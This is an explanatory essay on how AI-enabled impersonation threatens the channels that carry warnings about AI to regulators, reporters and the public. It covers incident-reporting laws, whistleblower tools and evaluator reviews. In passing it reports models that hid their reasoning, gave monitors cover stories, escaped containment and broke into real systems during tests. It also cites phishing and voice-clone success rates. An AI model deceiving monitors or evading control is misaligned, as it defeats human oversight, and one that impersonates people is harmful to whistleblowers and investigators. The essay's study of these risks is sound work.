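# Impersonation of journalists, regulators, auditors and lab staff, and its threat to the oversight of AI

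## Which channels carry warnings about AI, and whom do they depend on?

Companies that build advanced AI test their most capable models in private, so outsiders such as legislators and newspaper readers learn that a model escaped from a test, or misled the staff monitoring it, only when someone passes the news on. An *oversight channel* is a route by which information about such dangers reaches someone able to act on it. Most of these channels run through a *trusted intermediary*, a person or body, such as a reporter, regulator or auditor, that others rely on to pass the information on, check it or act on it. *Impersonation* means posing as a real person or office, or as an invented holder of a trusted role. It threatens these channels because the people at either end often never meet, and software that writes fluent messages and copies voices has made posing easy.

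On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios published one such warning, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). It reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed "sources familiar with the internal debates", some inside the companies and some outside. The sources described models that were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and models that hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a cover story. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

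Readers can't check any of this, because the models are inside the companies and the spokespeople Mills cited gave no details. OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Readers therefore have to trust that the two dozen people exist, that they are in a position to know, and that Mills and the editors confirmed both. They probably did, but readers can't see whatever checking they did, and everyone who read or repeated the story depended on it.

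Five channels carry warnings like this: the press, the incident reports that companies owe to public authorities, the tools that regulators offer to whistleblowers, outside evaluation, and public statements by people who give their names. The channels differ a good deal in how sender and recipient learn each other's identity.

### Incident reports to authorities

In this channel, a company writes to an authority named by law. The European Union, California and New York each have a law that sets the rules.

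The European rules are in the AI Act, which lawmakers amended in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 73, the provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and in any case within a fixed number of days after learning of it. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The report normally goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened.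 With some exceptions, it goes instead to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, if a company built the system on its own general-purpose model or if the AI is inside one of the very largest online platforms or search engines.

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it binds only providers of "high-risk" systems, and the July amendments postponed the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and border control, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. On a natural reading, the duty is in force but binds almost nobody yet. Since August 2025, a separate provision, Article 55, has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but it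 sets no deadline in days. The Act also excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service, so much of what Mills's sources described may fall outside it.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include loss of control over a model where someone dies or is injured as a result. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, the state may share the report with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the public cannot obtain it through a records request. If the danger is imminent, the developer must tell law enforcement within a day, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

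New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, resembles California's law but sets stricter deadlines. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to write further rules.

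| Law | Report goes to | Deadline | In force | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office | 15 days; 10 days after a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026, but high-risk rules only from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Osborne Clarke |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to law enforcement, if the threat is imminent | 1 January 2026 | Davis Wright Tremaine; California State Assembly |
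| New York RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |

When a company files one of these reports, the company and the state rarely have much trouble knowing who they are dealing with. The law specifies where the company must send the report, and few companies are large enough to have to file one in California. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* gives the law's thresholds as $500 million in annual revenue and a training run of 10^26 computing operations. An official who doubts a report from a company of that size can ask the company about it.

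Reports from the public are harder to verify. SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to take reports of critical safety incidents from any member of the public. CounselStack's copy of the statute lists what a report must contain: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved a company's internal use of a model. New York will open the same route in January 2027 with the same four requirements, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Neither list includes the sender's name. The omission may well be deliberate, since an employee who fears for their job might use the public route to stay anonymous, and the California office is free to ask for more than the statute requires. But someone posing as a worried engineer can also meet the legal minimum.

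Outsiders also cannot check the office's work directly. CalMatters (2025) reported that even the legislators and the Governor may receive the incident reports with trade secrets blacked out. From 2027 the office will publish a report on incidents reported by companies and the public. Its readers will depend on the office to have distinguished genuine reports from false ones.

### The AI Office's two tools

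An employee who doubts that the company will report can go directly to the regulator. The AI Office launched a whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it, provided they have a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models or of certain AI systems (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They may stay anonymous. The office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days, say within fourteen whether the matter falls under its remit, and give feedback on its actions within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Before then, their main safeguard was confidentiality.

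The European Commission's description of the tool does not explain how the AI Office can tell whether an anonymous writer works where they claim to. It does describe a secure inbox through which officials can put follow-up questions to a whistleblower who remains anonymous. A good question might expose an outsider, but a well-informed outsider could answer it correctly. Cryptographic methods exist for proving insider status without giving a name, but the Commission mentions none. Verification is easier for the whistleblower, who starts from the Commission's own website and can be fairly confident of reaching the AI Office if that website is genuine.

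The AI Office's complaints tool, by contrast, is open to any person or organisation, with or without a connection to an AI company, and the European Commission states that it is not anonymous. Complainants must give identification and contact details, and the system issues a reference number for later correspondence. The Commission again does not explain how officials verify the information submitted. A name and an e-mail address allow officials to reply, but until someone checks them, they show only who the complainant claims to be.

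The complaints tool accepts complaints about AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence, but not complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of developers of general-purpose models. Only companies that build on another firm's model have a separate route for complaints about those duties. A member of the public who suspects that a developer has kept quiet about a serious incident with its most powerful model therefore cannot use the named channel, and can use the anonymous one only with a professional connection. Someone without one is likely to go to a reporter.

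### Outside evaluators

Evaluators are organisations that test models, or examine a company's evidence about them, and report their findings to officials, other researchers and the public. The company supplies the material. Company and evaluator usually know each other well, because they have a signed agreement and named contacts. For example, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak, one of three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, says he was OpenAI's technical contact when the evaluator METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. The public knows the evaluator only by its name and record.

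A review by METR in October 2026 showed how much depends on that name. Anthropic had concluded in a risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version persuaded them that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

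Someone who read only the public report would thus have thought too well of the monitoring. The correction comes from three named reviewers and concerns documents that readers are not allowed to see. Readers also rely on the reviewers' account of the terms of their work. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing, and that after its comments they altered some wording and clarified some points but changed no conclusions.

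The dependence was greater a few weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR had much fuller access this time, but Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, a reason with some merit. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

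The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks this is a poor basis for safety standards. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. If that is right, the public depends on an evaluator's judgment as well as its honesty, and would do better to see the evidence and debate it. METR's reviews may still be worth having, since they told readers something about Anthropic's monitoring that Anthropic's own publication had not. But the more evidence an evaluator has to withhold, the more readers must rely on its reputation, and the more an impostor could gain by using its name.

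Sometimes a request for evidence leads a company to find a problem it had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which its Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR, it came across a set of transcripts it had missed, and found the fourth incident there. A wider search of some 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

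### The press and public statements

Reporters carry warnings when the official routes are closed or nobody has used them. Nolan describes a case in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew about the hijacking for months and did not disclose it until independent researchers made it public.

In the press channel, a reporter and an insider must each confirm that the other is who they claim to be, and the law gives the insider a strong motive to stay anonymous while doing so. According to Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI whom Nolan quotes, California protects employees from dismissal when they disclose information to the government, to law enforcement or inside their own company, but not when they go to the press or to private outsiders. An employee who talks to Axios therefore takes a greater risk than one who writes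 to the Office of Emergency Services, which is why the two dozen sources are unnamed and the reader has to rely on Mills.

In a public statement, a named speaker addresses the audience without an intermediary, and how sure the audience can be of the speaker's identity depends on the setting. On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a subcommittee of the US Senate's homeland security committee that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what observers had seen AI systems do (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). His identity was not in doubt, because the subcommittee had invited him and METR published the written text itself. Readers of Anthropic's account of its four incidents have slightly weaker evidence of who wrote it, since they rely on its appearance on the company's own website.

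A post on a social network gives readers even less evidence of who is speaking. Mills supports the Axios story with posts on X by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and by the head of alignment at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned on X in September that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Readers identify such speakers by an account name, and perhaps by whether colleagues and reporters treat the account as genuine. That is usually enough for a famous executive, but readers have much less evidence that an account belongs to a researcher little known outside the field.

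### Who sent it, was it altered, is it true?

Anyone who receives a warning through one of these channels has three things to find out, and can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

*Authentication* means checking that a message comes from the person or body named as its sender. Mills presumably did this with each source. California's statute does not require it for reports from the public, and the Commission has not said how it authenticates messages for either tool.

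A warning can also be altered on its way to the public without a forger being involved. Two days after the Axios story, Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) opened by attributing the warning to "more than two dozen OpenAI and Anthropic employees". Mills had cited sources familiar with the debates, and had said that some of them were outside the companies. The change looks like ordinary compression, and Novara referred to "sources" in its next paragraph, but it made the warning sound better founded than it was. Anyone can catch the change by checking the Axios story, whereas a leaked memo or recording often has no public original to check against.

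Neither check can establish whether a warning is true. A real employee can misread an experiment, exaggerate or lie. METR's October review was written by the people named on it, and METR's website carries their text unaltered, but a reader cannot tell whether they judged Anthropic's monitoring correctly without seeing the examples they saw. Conversely, a stranger with an invented name and job title might send California's Office of Emergency Services an accurate account of an incident, and an official who discarded it because the name was false would miss a true warning.

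## How does impersonation damage a reporting channel?

An impostor can pose as a source with a warning or as someone who receives such warnings. Recipients may believe a fake source's report. False reports may also take up time that investigators need for true ones, and recipients who have seen enough fakes may stop believing true reports. When the impostor poses as a recipient, a real source may confide in them and give away a name or a document.

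Some of this damage is easier to notice than the rest. A company falsely accused of hiding an incident will complain, and a newspaper can print a correction. Wasted hours show up as a backlog. But a source who has told an impostor where they work may not learn of the mistake until they lose their job. An office that disbelieves true warnings also leaves hardly any trace of the error, because nobody keeps a list of the true warnings it discarded.

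### How one kind of damage leads to another

Someone who steals a source's documents can use them to build a false report. *Tainted Leaks* (Hulcoop, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2017) traced a case from outside AI. According to the University of Toronto's Munk School, where the researchers worked, the journalist David Satter fell for phishing, a deceptive message meant to obtain a password, account access or confidential information. The operators stole personal material that later appeared in public as a "leak", with falsehoods added. Scott-Railton said such leaks "plant fakes in a forest of facts". The genuine documents make the invented ones believable. Someone who phished a whistleblower at an AI company could likewise hide a false memo among real internal ones, and exposing the false memo would then cast doubt on the real ones as well.

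Delay and distrust can both expose a source. An employee who hears nothing from an overloaded regulator may turn to a stranger who offers to listen, with no good way to check who the stranger is. An editor who has printed one hoax will probably ask the next source for a staff badge or an employment contract. That is sensible, but an impostor hunting for whistleblowers would ask for the same thing, and the request looks less suspicious as more honest reporters make it.

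### What a flood of false reports does to an office

Suppose an office receives 50 genuine and 50 false reports a month. Staff spend two hours screening each one, and they pass 90% of the genuine reports and 10% of the false ones to investigators. Then someone automates the writing of false reports, and the office receives 1,950 of them a month instead of 50. These figures are illustrative, but the same arithmetic applies to any screening process that makes mistakes.

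| | Ordinary month | Flooded month |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine reports received | 50 | 50 |
| False reports received | 50 | 1,950 |
| Genuine reports passed (90%) | 45 | 45 |
| False reports passed (10%) | 5 | 195 |
| Genuine share of those passed | 90% | about 19% |
| Hours of screening | 200 | 4,000 |

The staff screen reports as accurately in the flooded month as they did before, but about four in five of the reports that pass are now fake.

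Say the office receives G genuine and F false reports, and passes a share h of the genuine ones and a share a of the false ones. The genuine share of what passes is then hG / (hG + aF). When F rises 39-fold, as it does here, a has to fall 39-fold to keep that share the same. The office would have to pass no more than 5 of the 1,950 false reports, or about 0.26%, where it used to pass 10%.

Computer security specialists know this problem from software that watches networks for break-ins. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* showed that, on reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate limits how useful such software can be, and that the rate it needs may be too low to attain. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by how often it detects real events while forgetting how rare those events are.

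The office could screen more strictly, but a stricter screen usually rejects more genuine reports too. If the new standard passes 1% of the false reports and only half of the genuine ones, investigators receive about 20 false reports and 25 genuine ones. More than half of the reports they receive are then genuine, up from one in five, but the office has rejected another 25 genuine reports.

The extra reports also take time to screen. Screening 100 reports takes a little more than one full-time employee, and screening 2,000 takes about 25. An office that can't hire has time for only 100 of the 2,000, and if it picks them at random, it will read two or three genuine ones. AI might help by cutting screening from two hours to six minutes a report, which would bring the total back to 200 hours. But faster screening alone wouldn't restore the investigators' 90%, because the software would also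 have to be 39 times better at rejecting fakes.

Investigators who keep receiving fake reports may also stop investigating. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) found something like this in a laboratory game about corporate fraud. An employer could misbehave, an employee could report it, truthfully or not, and a prosecutor could pay to investigate. In one version, the employer could fire an employee who reported. In another, anyone who reported kept their job, even if the report was false.

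Protection brought in more true reports, but also many more false ones. Unproductive employees, whom employers wanted to fire anyway, made a false report in 81% of the cases where the employer had done nothing wrong, up from 23%. The share of reports based on real misbehaviour fell from 71% to 58%, and prosecutors investigated 65% of reports instead of 93%. Prosecutors also grew warier with experience, investigating 73% of reports in the first ten rounds with protection and 57% in the last ten, while employers misbehaved no less than before.

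The sizes of these effects depend on the payoffs in the game, so a real office may not show the same percentages. The false reporters were also employees, not impostors, which affects the remedy. When Mechtenberg and colleagues gave protection only to employees whose reports an investigation had confirmed, false reports became much rarer. An impostor has no job at the company to protect, so that rule would give them no reason to stop. But the prosecutors' reaction probably carries over, since they could not see who was lying or why, only that reports had become less reliable.

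### What a few impostors do to sources

A source faces a different calculation. Suppose someone claiming to be a reporter writes to a researcher at an AI company. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, B the benefit if the researcher's warning reaches a real reporter, and L the loss if an impostor learns who the researcher is. The expected value of speaking is pB − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p exceeds L/(L + B).

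If the loss from talking to an impostor equals the benefit of talking to a real contact, a researcher should talk when the contact is more likely real than not. If the loss is five times the benefit, the contact should be at least 83% likely to be real, and at 20 times, about 95%. A ratio of 20 seems plausible for someone who could lose a career over a warning that may change little. That researcher should talk if they think 3% of such approaches are fake, but keep quiet if they think 6% are. News of a few impostors can therefore silence many researchers who have never been approached by one.

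This simple model errs in both directions. It leaves out the risk of talking to a real reporter. If even a genuine contact carries a 5% risk of exposing the source, through a hacked phone or a careless detail in the story, then at a ratio of 20 the source has nothing to gain on balance by speaking to anyone. But Mechtenberg and colleagues point out that employees who report fraud often feel morally obliged to, and for them B may be large. A source can also raise p, for instance by replying through a number they looked up themselves.

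Another case from outside AI, in Pakistan, suggests that one exposed impersonation can deter many people. In 2011 the CIA used a vaccination campaign as cover while trying to get DNA from children in the compound where it suspected Osama bin Laden was hiding. The Guardian revealed the ruse that July, and the Pakistani Taliban then told parents that health workers were spies. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compared children born before and after the disclosure, in districts with different levels of support for Islamist groups. Vaccination rates in districts with high support fell by between 23% and 39% relative to districts with low support.

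Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that vaccination drives were no less intense in the affected districts, and that parents there also became less likely to take sick children to a doctor. In districts with little support for Islamist groups, however, vaccination held steady. The ruse did damage where a hostile group was ready to exploit it, and the study can't separate the effect of the disclosure from that of the propaganda that followed. A company that wanted its staff to keep quiet might similarly exploit impersonation by warning them, truthfully, that some reporters are fake.

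The office's problem also gets worse when sources stay silent. If half of the genuine sources in the flooded month are too frightened to write, about 22 genuine reports pass screening alongside 195 false ones, and genuine reports drop from 19% to about 10% of those that pass.

### Why effort used to count as evidence

In the ordinary month, the office could screen fairly well partly because a convincing false report took work. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when such effort is informative. In Spence's example, employers can't tell workers worth 2 from workers worth 1, but they can see how much education each has. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but it costs the less able workers twice as much. They pay y for y units, while the more able pay y/2.

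Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else, and that y units of education cost the less able y and the more able y/2. The less able won't get the education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more able will if 2 − y*/2 is greater than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2, so employers can then tell the two groups apart by their education. Now suppose a machine does the coursework for the less able, which lowers their cost to y/2 as well. They will stay out only if y* is above 2, but the more able will take part only if y* is below 2, so no standard separates the two groups.

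Convincing technical detail in a report about an AI company has helped officials tell insiders from impostors, much as education helps employers tell job applicants apart. An engineer who watched a test go wrong could describe it in an hour, while an outsider might have needed weeks of study to invent something as good. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have reduced the outsider's work far more than the engineer's. Officials can still tell the two apart by details they can check against the company's records, but no longer by details that merely sound right.

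Impersonation harms whistleblowers more than reporters or evaluators. Spence observed that signalling costs take the place of reputation for people who enter a market too rarely to build one. An evaluator such as METR publishes repeatedly and has a reputation to lose, but an employee who reports a danger may do so only once, often anonymously, and can offer little evidence beyond the report itself.

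The best measurements of the change come from hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding work on Freelancer.com. Before language models, an application one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. After language models arrived, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job. In a simulated market where applications carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

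Other experiments suggest a smaller loss. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, estimated that giving senders ChatGPT made employers and startup investors 4–9% less accurate at telling good candidates from bad. Accuracy improved for senders from non-English-speaking countries, so the software may help an engineer with a true warning and poor English to be taken seriously. However, all these senders were real applicants improving real applications, and someone who also invents the applicant has more to gain from the software.

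### One person posing as many witnesses

When reporters and officials doubt a claim, they often look for a second source. The Axios story about unreleased models was credible because more than two dozen people backed it. Such corroboration works only if the sources are separate people.

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur examined the same difficulty in networks of computers that belong to strangers. As a safeguard, such networks give the same task to several machines, on the assumption that a dishonest owner controls only a few. In a Sybil attack, one participant presents many identities and so receives several copies of the task. Douceur proved that, under realistic conditions, nobody can rule out such an attack unless a central authority vouches that each identity belongs to a separate participant.

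The proof has four parts, and each has a rough counterpart in an investigator's work:

- A participant with ten times the resources of the weakest member can pass as ten members. An investigator who tests strangers by making them answer long questions is relying on nobody having the stamina to play ten people. Someone with a language model has it.
- Unless the tests all take place at the same moment, one participant can pass as any number, by taking them in turn. Interviews usually happen one after another.
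- If a fixed number of accepted members can vouch for a newcomer, that many cheats can admit as many invented members as they like. Four fake employees can introduce a fifth.
- If different members run their tests at different times, even the weakest cheat can win separate groups of vouchers for separate identities. Newsrooms rarely compare their sources.

Douceur's result applies to strangers who know each other only through messages. The model leaves out direct physical links because a physical link already identifies whoever is at the other end. The result therefore applies to a reporter who has only exchanged encrypted messages with five accounts, but not to one who has met five sources in person. A reporter could also rely on an authority that knows who everyone is. For the staff of an AI company, the obvious authority is the company itself, and a whistleblower may have good reason to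 hide from it.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

Until recently, a recording could settle a disagreement between witnesses. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings support testimony in two ways. They correct false statements after the fact. For example, Richard Nixon denied for months that he had any part in the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his office revealed that he had ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. Recordings also discourage people from lying in the first place, because anyone who speaks about a public event knows that a tape of it may turn up. Rini considers this second effect more important.

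A recording can do this because viewers do not have to take the word of the person who made it. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* explains Rini's view that the person filming might not even have noticed what the viewer sees. Deepfakes, recordings fabricated by machine learning, threaten that independence. Rini worries less that people will believe deepfakes than that they will come to distrust all recordings. A recording would then be like any other testimony, only as reliable as whoever supplied it. Someone caught on a genuine recording could call it fake, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend.

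Distrust of recordings makes it harder for sources who fear exposure to stay anonymous. An employee might, for example, secretly record managers agreeing to hide an incident. While people trust recordings, the employee can send the file anonymously, because the voices are the evidence. Once a recording's credibility depends on its source, a reporter has to know who made it and may have to tell readers something about that person.

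Rini describes these consequences as speculative. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, disputes Rini's account and argues that deepfakes are not particularly well suited to producing believable political misinformation. This argument is stronger against the fear that people will believe false recordings than against the fear that they will dismiss true ones.

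### Is any of this new?

Forgery is old, and institutions have survived it. Arthur Conan Doyle vouched for photographs of fairies in 1920, and Stalin's retouchers removed comrades from official pictures. People got used to knowing that photographs could be faked, and they might get used to easily generated text and cloned voices in the same way.

Rini argues that people coped with doctored photographs by turning to video. In an interview in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Rini doubts that there is another medium to fall back on: "It's not clear to me that there's a ledge after this one." Rini also thinks that moving images grip people more than stills do, and that forgers will be able to produce them in bulk. Another of Rini's points matters more for a reporting channel. Investigators test a doubtful claim by asking for further evidence. When Donald Trump's campaign said in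 2016 that no camera had caught its manager grabbing a reporter, journalists found two videos from different angles, which were convincing because nobody could have faked them overnight. Asking for a second video proves little if a forger can produce one on request.

Lower costs also change who gets attacked. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a convincing approach takes $500 worth of work and succeeds one time in a hundred. It is worth trying only if the payoff is more than $50,000. If each attempt costs 50 cents, the payoff need only be more than $50. In an interview with New Philosopher, Rini made the same point about video, which had become cheap enough "that ordinary people can do it to ordinary targets". Junior safety researchers and newsletters with two staff used to be safer because few forgers would spend weeks deceiving them.

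Automated conversation undermines the older defence of asking follow-up questions. An official who doubted a letter could write back with questions, and a forger had to spend at least as long answering them as the official spent asking. The AI Office's secure inbox for anonymous whistleblowers relies on follow-up questions in much the same way. A language model can answer at any hour, in character, for hundreds of invented employees at once. Forgers still need a person for some things, and a model with no inside knowledge of a company will eventually make a mistake, but the official now runs out of time first. In early 2026, a hoaxer who claimed to work for a food-delivery company gave reporters AI-made documents to support the story.

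Institutions are adapting to AI-written text. *Signaling in the Age of AI (2025)* found that employers on Freelancer responded to AI-written cover letters within six months by giving more weight to a worker's past jobs on the platform. It also warned that the loss of information could do more harm in markets without such a record. Anonymous reporting has no such record. Regulators and newsrooms can protect themselves by listening mainly to people they already know, and many probably will. An engineer who has just seen a model do something alarming, but has never spoken to a regulator or journalist, will then find it harder to be heard.

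## How well can AI pass for a particular person?

Officials and reporters who listen mainly to people they already know are safe only if impostors can't pass for those people. Researchers have tested this with voices, writing and video, but many of their experiments measure whether the fake seems human, not whether it resembles a particular person. An AI voice can sound human without sounding anything like the evaluator it imitates. A regulator who gets a call from someone claiming to be an evaluator they know can compare the voice with the one they remember, while a reporter called by an unknown engineer can only judge whether the caller seems to be a real person.

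### Voices

A *voice clone* is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 US residents from two recordings each. They used ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offers cloning from $5 a month.

In the first experiment, 304 listeners heard two clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener answered "same person" 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Listeners gave that answer only 11% of the time for two real people with similar voices, so they weren't simply giving it for every pair.

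Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% that guessing would again give. They therefore mistook about four in ten clones for real speech, even though they were listening for fakes. But none of them knew the speakers, and someone who has worked with a person for years might do better.

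*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested only how human AI voices sound. Fifty listeners labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real voices as human, a difference small enough to be chance. Another 50 heard generic AI voices, which copy nobody in particular, and labelled 41% of them as human. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from every recording, which may have made the real speakers sound less human than they would on the phone.

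Good fakes made people doubt real speech. Both experiments used the same human recordings, but listeners called 81% of them human when the fakes were generic voices and only 62% when the fakes were clones. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an online game in which 1,768 players judged clips from real speakers and 138 speech systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, about as many as in a 2021 version of the game, but they recognised only 64.1% of the real clips, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong think people have become more suspicious of recordings in general, though the newer game also had better fakes, which might explain part of the drop. Whatever the cause, a genuine source who calls a regulator may meet the same suspicion.

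Practice helps a little. Players in the game, who were told the right answer after every clip, scored 67% in their first five rounds and 71% after fifteen, though weaker players dropping out may explain some of the gain. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech but did not make their answers more accurate.

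The worst human scores come from a very small study, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026). In it, 22 people listened to 16 clips of scam calls and judged whether each speaker was human or AI. They were right 37.5% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They relied on pauses and filler words as signs of a human speaker, but the researchers had written those into the AI voices' scripts too. The clips contained only two AI voices and two human ones, so the score may reflect those four voices more than AI speech in general.

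### Writing

Much of what reaches a newsroom or a regulator is text. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested whether language models could imitate the writing of ordinary people, rather than famous authors. It gave each model a few samples of someone's writing and a summary of a new text to produce, then used two authorship programs to judge whether the same person could have written the result. The models struggled to pass as that person. Language models have improved a great deal since then, and a busy official is probably easier to fool than two programs built to compare styles.

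Newer studies differ in how much information they give the model about the person it imitates. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) tests models that have seen one sample of the author's writing. In *Who are you?* (2026), the model gets a person's past messages, a profile of their style and a short autobiography. The instructions include a warning that a single wrong detail could spoil the imitation. Impostors are probably weakest on such details, since a few leaked e-mails may show how an engineer writes but not what the engineer told a reporter in person.

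A phishing e-mail often doesn't need to imitate the supposed sender's style, because few recipients know it. In a 2024 trial, Heiding and colleagues sent phishing e-mails to 101 volunteers. About 54% of recipients clicked on links in messages that AI had researched and written by itself, the same share as for messages by human experts. The share for generic messages was 12%.

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested what makes such messages convincing by showing simulated AI-written e-mails to 180 working adults in the US. Each added level of personal detail raised by 28% the odds that a reader intended to click, enough to turn a 20% chance into about 24%. Messages from a named person who mentioned a coworker did better than messages from a department. Among people who didn't intend to click, more personal detail also meant that fewer would report the message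 and more would just delete it. An AI company's security team might therefore receive the fewest reports about the most convincing forgeries. However, the participants knew they were in a study and only said what they would do.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared other phishing e-mails with ones that AI had tailored using people's public social media posts. Readers rated the AI-written e-mails 4.17 for realism on average, and a separate group rated the others 3.77. Readers were less suspicious of AI-written e-mails that seemed more personal.

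### Video

Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes*, showed 24 people 104 silent clips of about 13 seconds and asked after each one whether the person on screen was, for example, Barack Obama. Some clips were face swaps, in which software puts one person's face on footage of another. Viewers accepted 32% of the face swaps of famous people as the real person, but only 8% of the clips of human lookalikes, probably because a face swap, unlike a lookalike, has more or less the right face.

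Familiarity with a face didn't help viewers spot fakes. Viewers accepted 20% of the fakes of actors they had only just been introduced to, a lower share than for celebrities. But they also rejected 28% of the genuine clips of those actors, compared with 10% for celebrities. Arisoy and colleagues suggest that familiarity makes people overconfident. They also recorded viewers' brain activity and eye movements, and found no sign that viewers unconsciously noticed the fakes they had accepted.

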